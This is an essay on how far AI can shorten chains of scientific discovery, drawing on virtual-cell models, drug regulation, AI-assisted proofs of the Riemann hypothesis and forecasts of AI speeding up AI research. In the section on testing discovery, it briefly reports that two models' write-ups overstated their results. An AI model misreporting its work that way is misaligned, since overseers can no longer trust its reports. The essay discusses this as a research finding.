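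In predicting the effect of disturbing a single gene missing from the training data, none of the models tested was consistently more accurate than the average response to disturbing other genes. The best predictions came from a linear model trained on the same kind of experiment in a different cell line. Training on such experiments helped more than training on millions of measurements of undisturbed cells. *Systema* similarly found that simple averages did about as well as established models on ten datasets.

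More recent tests are slightly more encouraging. More than 300 teams submitted final entries to a 2025 contest, and Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports clear progress in identifying which genes respond. Almost all the entries still did worse than the baseline on average error. The winning approaches combined deep learning with ordinary statistics. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, calls the question unsettled because the complex models do better on some measures.

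*VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared six prediction models and three baselines on cancer cell lines, some chosen to be unlike those in the training data. The overall correlation between predicted and real responses was only 3 per cent lower for the unfamiliar cells than for randomly chosen ones, but the overlap between the 50 genes predicted to respond most and the 50 that did was 21 per cent lower. The second figure would matter more to a biologist who used the predictions to choose the next experiment.

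Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) sets a harder task, asking for predictions in six cell lines without providing any examples of how those lines respond. Accurate predictions would be especially valuable for cells that biologists can't grow or alter in the laboratory.

Virtual cells have much less to learn from than weather models. *Toward trustworthy virtual cells* points out that most of the data come from short experiments on a few cell lines and measure only RNA. Biologists also lack equations for a whole cell that could generate more examples, as DFT did for GNoME, so they have to run more experiments, and each round takes as long as the cells need to grow and respond.

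### Where learned models go wrong

The most obvious danger for a learned model is conditions unlike its training data, but it can be hard to tell which conditions those are. When researchers removed strong tropical cyclones from the training data of the FourCastNet model, it predicted the most powerful storms poorly. Yet another model, GraphCast, forecast the 2024 Dubai floods up to eight days ahead, although the rainfall was about twice the highest in its training data for that region. Messori and colleagues cite the likely explanation that similar storms had occurred elsewhere in the world.

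A surrogate can also be wrong because its source is wrong. One compound of lanthanum, manganese and oxygen appears very unstable in DFT calculations, even though chemists make it routinely. This error probably made one of the A-Lab's targets look stable when it wasn't. Every attempt to make the target produced the supposedly unstable compound instead. These physical tests exposed an error that more DFT calculations of the same kind would have repeated.

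Errors also build up when a model uses its own output as the next input. If an error starts at size e and grows by a factor g at each step, then after n steps it is

e × gⁿ.

GraphCast forecasts the weather six hours at a time, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. If an initial error grew by 10 per cent per step, it would end up 45 times as large. Physics-based forecasts have this problem too, because small disturbances in the atmosphere grow. Forecasters deal with it by starting again from new observations several times a day.

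Researchers who build one prediction on another face the same risk as with untested protein designs. Even if each prediction were 95 per cent likely to be right, nearly a quarter of five-step chains would contain a mistake, and they would have to find it and redo the work that followed.

### Tests that regulators still require

Even an accurate prediction may not be enough to get a drug approved. A 2022 US law removed the requirement to test new drugs on animals. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a plan to replace many animal tests with computer models and lab-grown human tissue, starting with antibody drugs. The agency aims to make animal safety studies the exception within three to five years. In December 2025 it proposed dropping or shortening six-month toxicity studies in monkeys for many antibodies.

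These changes may save less time than money, because companies often run long animal studies during early human trials. Companies also have to justify the models they use instead. Under draft FDA guidance from January 2025, a company that submits evidence from an AI model should define the question it is using the model to answer and show that the model is reliable enough for that purpose. The company needs more evidence when a wrong answer could do more harm.

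The FDA still requires trials in people. These usually start with a small group to find a safe dose, then use a larger group to look for benefits, and end with a trial large enough to measure those benefits. Each trial depends on the results of the one before.

About 90 per cent of drugs fail in clinical trials, according to the Arc Institute. Trials are so expensive that a company may have to test its candidates one after another, and it would then need ten attempts on average per success. A model that doubled the success rate to 20 per cent would reduce this to five attempts and halve the expected wait. But the successful drug would still have to go through every trial, and a trial to show that it prevents heart attacks over five years would last at least that long.

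## Whether AI can find shorter routes to a result

Mathematics is a good place to look for AI that shortens a chain of discoveries, because a proof only has to be correct, while a drug has to go through trials even if a model correctly predicts that it works. In 2026, AI helped to settle several of the most famous problems in mathematics.

AI could reach a result sooner by taking the known steps faster, by connecting existing results that nobody had connected, or by skipping a step that people thought necessary. Suppose a theorem seems to be ten steps away and each step takes mathematicians a year. If AI makes every step ten times faster, the proof takes one year but still requires all ten steps. But if the theorem follows from two papers already in print, the ten steps were never necessary, and the theorem can be proved as soon as somebody combines the papers.

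### The share of zeros on the line

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. It states that all the zeros that affect the primes lie on the critical line, the vertical line in the complex plane where the real part is 1/2. Mathematicians hadn't been able to prove this, but they had proved that at least 41.6 per cent of these zeros are on the line.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had raised this to 67.2 per cent. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked it to attempt the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran numerical checks and reviewed one another's work.

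The new proof combined existing results. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery developed techniques for studying the zeros, but they assumed that the hypothesis was true. Several mathematicians had recently found ways to remove that assumption. Claude combined their work with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. Because some of these results were recent, the connection can't have been possible for very long.

The main step was an inequality about a quadratic form, in which zeros on the line produce positive parts and zeros off it produce negative parts. The simplest inequality of this kind works for any list of numbers with a positive sum. If S is the sum of the numbers and Q is the sum of their squares, then at least

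S² / Q

of them must be positive. If 100 numbers have a sum of 80 and their squares add up to 100, for example, at least 64 are positive. Nobody has to find out which ones they are.

Anthropic did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis.

### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

On 6 October, OpenAI released 377 results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This says that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part greater than some fixed number B less than 1. OpenAI's model proved it with B = 7/8, while the Riemann hypothesis is the stronger claim that B can be 1/2. The error in the usual estimate of the number of primes up to x is then not much larger than x^B. For x = 10²⁴, x^B is about 10²¹ if B is 7/8, compared with 10¹² if B is 1/2.

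Mathematicians had long expected that a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis would need new concepts. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the AI needed none and instead found hidden connections between old ones. Its proof relied partly on techniques developed by Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł, who have since been working to understand it. This is the clearest example of AI avoiding a step that experts thought necessary, though nobody can say how long inventing the new concepts would have taken.

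Liu (2026), in *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, explains how the proof works. It calculates one average in two ways. The first gives a direct upper limit on the average's size. The second contains a term divided by a relative of the zeta function, so a zero of that function too far to the right would make the term bigger than the limit allows. Balancing the two calculations gives

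B = 11/12 − ℓ/4,

where ℓ measures how much of the average's total length the proof assigns to specially chosen primes.

B is 11/12 when ℓ = 0 and 7/8 when ℓ = 1/6, but one estimate needed for the 7/8 bound works only if there are no zeros beyond 11/12. The proof therefore has to establish the weaker bound first. Liu notes that this stage can't be skipped unless someone replaces the estimate.

Liu then used AI tools to adjust the parameters and lowered B to 0.874957, in a paper dated four days after OpenAI's release. The absorption lag was very short, but the gain was small. Under the formula, more adjustments could not have reached the full hypothesis. Because ℓ is part of a total length of 1, it can't exceed 1, so B can't fall below 2/3 without a different balance between the two calculations.

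### The proof of the full hypothesis

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers a generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean code, without a paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

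*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the argument's main idea. Mathematicians had used Stepanov's method to prove a similar hypothesis about curves over finite number systems. The method uses polynomials that equal zero several times over at the same point, as x² does at x = 0. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repetition, which is called multiplicity. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, a standard way of turning one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over primes up to X, the chain has about √X lifts.

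The rest of the argument is better understood. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an illustrated guide, explains that the chains give an upper limit on certain sums over primes. A zero to the right of the critical line would break this limit, so there are none. The zeros are symmetrical about the line, so there are none to the left either.

Mathematicians had not expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* reports that Terence Tao, discussing the quasi-Riemann result, predicted that people and AI together might prove the full hypothesis by 2050. The proof came about six weeks later. If experts can misjudge the time to a proof this badly, their opinions are a poor guide to how many steps it needs.

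### Whether each result needed the one before

The November proof did not assume either of the other two results, although the three look like a chain. Its code depends directly only on Mathlib, as the Lean and Mathlib communities point out. The code could in principle contain its own proof of an earlier bound, but in the illustrated guide's outline, the argument derives a region without zeros rather than starting from one.

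| Result (2026) | No zeros with real part above | Earlier result in this table that it needed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first stage (October) | 11/12, or 0.917 | None |
| OpenAI's main theorem (October) | 7/8, or 0.875 | The 11/12 bound |
| Liu (October) | 0.874957 | The 7/8 bound |
| Alpöge and Claude (November) | 1/2 | None |

Others also built on the October theorem. *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lowered its bound from 7/8 to 0.8748867. *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) assumed 7/8, without checking OpenAI's proof, to bound a constant that is zero or less exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. The November proof made both bounds obsolete within weeks. Anyone extrapolating from the steps between 11/12 and 0.8748867 would have predicted a very long chain of results before one reached 1/2.

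Ji (2026), in *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)*, adapted OpenAI's method to a different number system, which gave a shorter proof of the weaker hypothesis but a bound of only 599/600. Either proof works for someone who just needs some bound below 1, but Ji's is not enough for someone who needs 7/8.

The October release did influence the November proof, but through its argument for a different result, that Siegel zeros don't exist. These are hypothetical zeros of Dirichlet L-functions very close to 1, and the 7/8 theorem already rules them out, so the result was redundant. But Alpöge recognised the argument as a version of Stepanov's method without multiplicity, and the timeline of the proof begins on 6 October, the day OpenAI released the argument. A graph showing only which theorems imply which would omit this link, because the later proof used the argument's idea and not its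 conclusion.

By 20 October the Siegel argument was widely known among number theorists. In *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) invited people to explore related arguments with AI. Others might therefore have noticed the connection to Stepanov's method, so it is hard to say how much later the proof would have come without Alpöge.

People also guided the search to different degrees. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a comparison between OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt, and Alpöge's months of repeated work with Claude. Alpöge chose the general direction, and Claude supplied much of the technique. The November proof is therefore stronger evidence of what an expert and an AI can do together than of what the AI could have done alone.

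### How deep the proof is

The available counts measure the proof's size, not the length of its longest chain of theorems. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* gives most of these counts.

| | Original, 20 November | Compact version, 25 November |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | About 17 million | About 76,000 |
| Files | 175,187 | 794 |

Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic made the compact version with Claude. It proves the same five theorems as the original in less than 1/200 as many lines. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the original, includes the longest chain of files in which each imports the next. As in mathlib, that chain may be longer than any chain of theorems, and both lengths depend partly on how Claude divided up the work.

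The chain of √X theta lifts does not measure depth either. Because X can be arbitrarily large and a proof has a fixed number of theorems, the proof must cover chains of every length at once, just as a single proof of the formula for the sum of the first n numbers covers every n.

Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, said that on a very early look, the proof seems to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands programme, a network of connections between number theory and the study of symmetry. Torres reported that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. To find this proof, an AI system that had only the mathematics of 1970 would have had to develop decades of theory first. AI greatly shortened the wait for a proof once that theory existed, but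 it did not show that the theory was unnecessary.

A simpler proof of the Riemann hypothesis might show that the theorem requires less earlier mathematics than the known proof uses. Alpöge expects a simpler proof soon, and other mathematicians are already looking for one. Rubinstein's 265-page working guide reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements that it does not fully prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that still lacks one arithmetic bound. Until somebody completes a shorter proof, the known one gives only an upper limit on how much earlier mathematics the theorem requires.

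Theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis became unconditional immediately, but extending the proof's method to other functions requires understanding it. Three days after the release, Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) concluded in *Initial Thoughts on RH* that work on the hypothesis could now begin.

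### Fluids and counterexamples

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a smoothly flowing fluid can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down, in finite time. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution on 8 September 2026. Tristan Buckmaster recounts in *Mathematics is a subject for the young* (2026) that, the night before the announcement, he and Alpöge released a result on the simpler Euler equations, which ignore internal friction.

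In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster used AI heavily to prove that a singularity can form even when no outside force acts on the fluid. They followed a route that experts had expected. They used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies nearby. AI seems mainly to have sped up the known steps.

The September result also shows a risk in measuring depth from formal proofs. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's result doesn't correspond to the written proof. Both proofs could be correct, but a dependency graph extracted from the Lean code would not describe the argument that people read.

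The Jacobian conjecture is a better candidate for a real shortcut. It said that any transformation built from polynomials can be reversed by another one if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much it stretches space at each point, is a nonzero constant. In the summer of 2026, Alpöge reported that Anthropic's Fable model had found a counterexample. Checking it only requires calculating the determinant and showing that two different points end up in the same place. Mathematicians could have done that check when the conjecture was new, 87 years earlier.

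The counterexample therefore has almost no depth, and it took so long to appear because it was hard to find. Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed. Good guesses can save decades in such a case, although Fable may have relied on much later mathematics to reach its guess.

An internal OpenAI model had already disproved another old conjecture in May. The Decoder reported that Paul Erdős proposed it in 1946 and that it limited how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. People can spend years trying to prove a conjecture that is false, and their failures don't show how deep in the technology tree the correct answer lies.

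### Records without a new method

AI has also made fast progress without finding a new route. Elliptic curves are equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and a curve's rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate its infinite families of fractional solutions. Mathematicians don't know whether the rank can be arbitrarily large. The record rank was 28 in 2006 and 29 in 2024. With AI's help, people reached 30 and 31 in August 2026, and 32 by November.

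According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, all the new record curves came from a technique that Noam Elkies developed in 2006, which involves slicing a particular surface in the right way. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist, has found several other useful surfaces since August, but most of the gain came from searching more. Li estimates that people have examined about 10¹⁹ curves, and three of them have a rank of at least 32. Proving whether ranks have an upper limit seems to need a new idea, and nobody involved in the search has seen a sign of one.

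More computers can examine more elliptic curves in parallel, but no finite number of examples can prove that ranks have no limit. That proof depends on a prerequisite that is still missing.

### Testing whether a model can make a discovery

Most of these successes were on famous problems that people chose to publicise, so they don't show how often AI succeeds. In a controlled test, researchers would ask a model to reproduce a discovery that people have already made but the model has not seen.

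*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 had achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models with prior knowledge of the method did better but still did not fully solve the task, so having the idea was not the only difficulty.

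The test covered one method, and stronger models have appeared since, so the percentages may be a poor measure of AI's present abilities. But Fable also found the Jacobian counterexample, so the same system can solve a problem that mathematicians couldn't for 87 years and still do badly at improving a training method.

Historical discoveries would allow many more tests. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 1905 and ask it to derive special relativity, which Albert Einstein published that year, or train one on text up to 1914 and ask it to derive general relativity. They could also estimate when the prerequisites were in place by moving the cutoff earlier. If a model trained on text from before 1890 derived special relativity, nothing published in the following 15 years could have been a strict prerequisite for it.

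A failure would be harder to interpret, because there is much less text from before 1905 than modern models train on, and the model might be too weak to use the prerequisites even if they were all in that text. A success could also be misleading, because a modern preface or footnote in a scanned book, or the question itself, might give away the answer. For example, asking a model to reconcile the laws of electricity with the idea that all steady motion is relative would give it much of what Einstein had to work out.

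Open problems avoid the first kind of leak, because no text contains the answer. In that respect, the Riemann hypothesis was a better test than relativity would be. But Bernhard Riemann had already stated the conjecture, so it tested whether AI could prove an existing conjecture rather than think of a new one.

### Why mathematics may be a special case

Checking a proof takes little time. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified 17 million lines within about a day, and Rubinstein's full comparison of the compact version with six proof checkers took five hours. Such quick checks make long chains of steps much more reliable. Suppose an AI system has to take 100 steps and gets each one right 90 per cent of the time. Its chance of getting them all right is about 0.003 per cent if it can't check anything until the end. If it can check each step immediately and retry the failures, it needs an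 average of about 111 attempts at individual steps to complete all 100.

Those attempts are fast only because mathematics doesn't require physical experiments. At a minute each, 111 attempts take less than two hours, but they would take 111 years if each were a year-long experiment. Laboratories could bring the total down towards 100 years by running several versions of each step at once, but going below that would require skipping steps or shortening the experiments.

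Another advantage was that Claude's 650 unsuccessful ideas about the zeta function took only computing time, whereas 650 failed drug trials would have required thousands of patients. Software shares many of these advantages, since programmers can run most programs within seconds. AI research shares them only in part, because testing a new training method means training a model, and the best methods for small models may not work for large ones.

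Mathematicians also write down most of what a proof needs. A biologist may depend on unpublished details that a model can't learn from papers, such as how to keep a difficult kind of cell alive. AI could still notice a connection in biology, like the one Don Swanson noticed between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, as quickly as it did in number theory. But testing the connection would still require finding patients and waiting to see how cold affected their fingers.

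## How far more AI researchers can speed up a chain of discoveries

Once a company has trained an AI model, it can run as many copies as its computers allow. A thousand copies could search a thousand pairs of fields for connections like Swanson's, but they would not shorten a 17-week trial of fish oil. Running more copies gives a parallel speedup, while a model that thinks faster gives a serial speedup. The benefit of either depends on how much of the research time is spent thinking rather than waiting for experiments to finish.

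### The research production function

Economists often describe research with the equation

growth in ideas = θ × L^λ × A^φ,

where L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing ideas and θ is a constant. The exponent φ is positive if existing ideas make new ones easier to find, and negative if the easy ideas have mostly gone. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce ideas twice as fast.

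λ is probably below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. At λ = 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers produce only ten times the output. AI copies might lose more than people do, since copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. They might also lose less, since they can share what they learn immediately.

Historical data rarely reveal λ by itself. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, according to an estimate in OpenAI's *AI as a scientific collaborator* (2026). Forty years of this is 20 doublings. In the equation, the percentage growth rate stays constant over that time only if

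18^λ = (2^20)^(1−φ),

which means that 1 − φ is about 0.2 × λ. If λ is 1, φ is 0.8, and if λ is 0.5, φ is 0.9. The history of chips fits both equally well, but they disagree about what a sudden hundredfold increase in researchers would do.

A direct test has to change the number of researchers and keep everything else the same. The group theory project that ran AI provers in parallel came close. Up to ten provers finished a theorem 4.2 times as fast as one, which implies a λ of about 0.6. But this was only one theorem, and the provers were given correct statements of every lemma in advance. λ may well be lower when nobody knows what the lemmas are.

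The smooth loss in this equation is quite different from the limit set by a critical path. For example, suppose the earlier field, with 1,000 results that each take one researcher-year and a longest chain of 20 results, starts with ten researchers.

| Researchers | Speedup if λ = 0.5 | Best possible speedup with a 20-year critical path |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 5 |
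| 1,000 | 10 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 5 |

With a fixed critical path, adding researchers can speed up discovery proportionally up to a point, after which more researchers make no difference. In the production function, extra researchers always help, but less than proportionally. Both descriptions could be right at different scales, because people who can't speed up one field can move to another. In that case, a λ measured across a whole economy would be of little use for predicting when a particular vaccine will arrive.

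### More copies or faster copies

Now suppose that everyone in a field, and every experiment, ran s times as fast. Each year would contain s years of ordinary work, so output would rise by the full factor of s, with no loss from working in parallel. With n times as many researchers as well, output would rise by

s × n^λ.

If a company has enough computing power for 10,000 copies at human speed, it would do better to run fewer copies faster.

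| Copies | Speed of each | Output compared with one human-speed copy (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Human | 100 times |
| 1,000 | 10 times human | 316 times |
| 100 | 100 times human | 1,000 times |

In practice, trading copies for speed is less favourable, because a chip produces more text in total when it serves many copies at once than when it serves one copy as fast as possible. Experiments also don't speed up with the model, which is a more serious problem.

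### A chain of twenty steps

Consider a chain of 20 discoveries in which each step takes three months of thought and then nine months of experiment.

| Change | Months | Years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 × (3 + 9) | 20 |
| Thought becomes 50 times faster | 20 × (0.06 + 9) | 15.1 |
| Half of the steps also need no experiment | 20 × 0.06 + 10 × 9 | 7.6 |
| The chain also shrinks to 15 steps, half of them without experiments | 15 × 0.06 + 7.5 × 9 | 5.7 |

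(The last row is an average. A real chain of 15 steps would have seven experiments and take 5.3 years, or eight and take 6.1.)

Making thought 50 times faster saves only 4.9 years, and instant thought would save barely any more. The last two rows show larger gains. Reliable predictions might remove some experiments, as AlphaFold did for many protein structures, and AI might find a route with fewer steps. All three changes together make the chain 3.5 times as fast.

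Extra copies and laboratories can shorten the chain in one way, by letting researchers guess ahead. Suppose each experiment could lead to any of ten follow-ups, and researchers can list them all beforehand. They could run the first experiment and all ten follow-ups at the same time, then discard the nine results they didn't need. That takes 11 experiments instead of two, but only nine months instead of 18.

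| Steps attempted at once | Experiments for the whole chain | Years, with thought 50 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 15.1 |
| 2 | 110 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 5,555 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 44,444 | 3.1 |
| 10 | About 2.2 billion | 1.6 |

Working in parallel can speed up a chain of discoveries, but the work required rises roughly tenfold for each further step attempted at once. This approach works best when experiments take little work and have few possible follow-ups. It doesn't work if the first experiment gives a result that nobody had listed as a possibility.

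### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI is likely to produce a century's worth of technological progress in ten years, even on conservative assumptions. Much of their case rests on the amount of cognitive labour AI can supply, which is growing more than twentyfold a year, according to Forethought's summary of the paper. If that growth continued for three years after AI matched the world's human researchers, there would be 8,000 times as much research labour. If output rises with the square root of research labour (λ = 0.5), it would still increase 89-fold.

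This is a good answer to the worry that extra researchers get in each other's way, but it doesn't address the critical path. A tenfold speedup would give the 20-step chain two years, enough for only two of its nine-month experiments. Either the other 18 steps would have to be done without experiments, or all 20 experiments would have to take about five weeks each. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect an "industrial explosion", in which AI and robots rapidly build more physical capacity. More laboratories would make it practical to guess ahead, but they wouldn't make cells grow faster.

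Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accounted more directly for serial steps in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essay imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, and a company could run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. With λ = 0.5, the formula above implies that a million copies at those speeds would raise output by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. Yet Amodei guessed that AI would speed up biology by a factor of ten or more, giving 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

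The difference comes from what Amodei thinks will limit AI. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, lists the five factors: experiments that take real time, missing data, systems that are inherently complex, people who resist or have to stay involved, and the laws of physics. Amodei was open to the idea of 1,000 years of biological progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both are at least hundredfold speedups, but these views are consistent if experiments have a minimum duration and scientists have to repeat them a minimum number of times. Biologists could follow many chains at once over ten years, but they couldn't finish a chain that needed two nine-month experiments in a row if they had only one year.

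"A century of progress" can mean two things. If it means as many useful discoveries as people would have made in a century, more AI researchers working in parallel can supply much of it. If it means the particular technologies that would have existed in 2125, some of those are probably at the end of long chains of discoveries, and how soon they arrive depends more on the slowest experiments in those chains than on the number of researchers.

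Charles Jones, who built the model of recipes, is more pessimistic because any task that stays slow, which he calls a weak link, can hold back the rest. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he points out that a desktop computer gives people 100 million times as many transistors as they had in the 1970s, but has not made them 100 million times as productive. Somebody still has to decide which hypothesis to test.

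By Amdahl's law, if 17 of 20 equal steps in a chain become instantaneous and three stay the same, the chain runs about 6.7 times as fast (20/3). Weak links can limit the gain even more when tasks run side by side. A factory with unlimited supplies of 17 of a car's 20 parts makes no extra cars if the other three stay scarce.

Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) uses a model of this kind to forecast economic growth. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports that output in this forecast is 4 per cent higher by 2040, and that an explosion in growth might not be detectable until after 2100. Jones and Tonetti also consider much faster scenarios. In the fastest, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's reply, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects automation to come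 sooner, and therefore expects growth of at least 30 per cent.

These forecasts cover the whole economy, not just research, so they aren't direct estimates of how fast science will advance. They differ mostly over when the last weak links will disappear. Amodei assumes an AI that can choose hypotheses itself, which would remove the weak link Jones gives as an example. A nine-month experiment would remain a weak link in either account.

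The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have another reason to doubt that AI will transform the economy within a few years. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that people and organisations adopt new technology slowly, and that some knowledge comes only from using a system in the real world, where mistakes can be dangerous. In the 15-step chain, a delay of one year before people trusted and used each result would add 14 years to the chain's 5.7 years. AI researchers could use one another's results without this delay, but it would remain wherever the next step was a clinical trial, changed how hospitals work, or needed a person's approval.

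### AI research as a test case

AI research should be one of the easier fields to speed up, because its experiments are computer programs. AI companies have started to publish figures about this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a process in which researchers design improvements, write tests for them, build the software to try them at scale, catch bugs during training, and add the best ones to the main model. A failure at any stage can hold up all the others.

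By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, for every day of human work. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, though computing power had also grown a lot. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' output. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks, which is close to what Jones would predict.

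A second report followed in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often agents finished research tasks without human help:

| Task | Earlier | Most recent |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
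| Monitoring training runs | Not given | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code to run and serve models | Not given | 25% (August to October) |

Suppose a project is a series of equally long tasks of two to four hours each, agents do 46 per cent of them instantly, and people do the rest at their old speed. The project then goes 1/(1 − 0.46), or about 1.9, times as fast, compared with 1.3 times at the March success rate. This leaves out the time people spend checking agents' work and the help agents give on tasks they can't finish. The success rates are also uncertain, because researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned.

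The researchers' valuations suggest a gain of roughly that size or slightly less. In a hypothetical survey, the median researcher would give up 40 per cent of their team's staff to keep the agents. If 60 people with agents are as good as 100 without, agents are equivalent to 1.7 times as many people. At λ = 0.5, that would raise output by only about 30 per cent. The same researcher would give up 30 per cent of the team's computing power, so extra agents evidently can't fully replace experiments.

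METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying the same question at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate of the total speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

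That is the best available evidence that AI is already speeding up a whole research process rather than single tasks, but outsiders can't check much of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, changed its forecasts largely because of this report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, about 2 to the power of 0.8. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4 per cent. They now expect AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AI that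 can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up all progress 1.7-fold is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive. At λ = 0.5, the speedup would take 2.9 times as much labour even if computing power were no obstacle. They estimated their dates by several methods, most of which extend recent trends. The simple extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup in November. The median moves later when they also require a speedup of only 1.2 in May, because such runs usually grow more slowly.

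Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks that forecasts of this kind rely too heavily on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares two estimates of how long a task AI should be able to complete 80 per cent of the time. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the estimate of about 12 minutes from inside OpenAI.

This is a strong objection to using benchmark results to measure how reliable agents are on real research, but a weaker one to METR's estimate for Anthropic, which measured how fast the models improved. Agents that fail half the time can still speed up research if someone can check their work quickly and have them retry. Naam's objection matters more for full automation, when nobody is left to catch the failures. Inventing new methods also remains hard for AI, as Epoch AI's test showed.

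### Whether the speedup can feed itself

Faster AI research could produce better AI researchers, who would then speed it up again. Suppose a better algorithm lets the same computers run proportionally more copies of these researchers, so that L in the production function grows in proportion to A. New ideas then arrive at a rate proportional to A^(λ+φ), and the percentage growth rate keeps rising if λ + φ is more than 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from past data that this feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, observes that naively extrapolating compounding acceleration from METR's figures leads to superintelligence within a year.

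But the equation has no minimum time for a step. Suppose that the first doubling of AI's efficiency takes 12 months, the second takes six, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Any number of doublings would then fit into 24 months. If every doubling needs at least two months of training and testing, ten doublings take 35 months instead of just under 24. The critical path then prevents runaway growth but still allows a thousandfold improvement in three years. A nine-month minimum would slow progress far more, and the same ten doublings would take 93 months.

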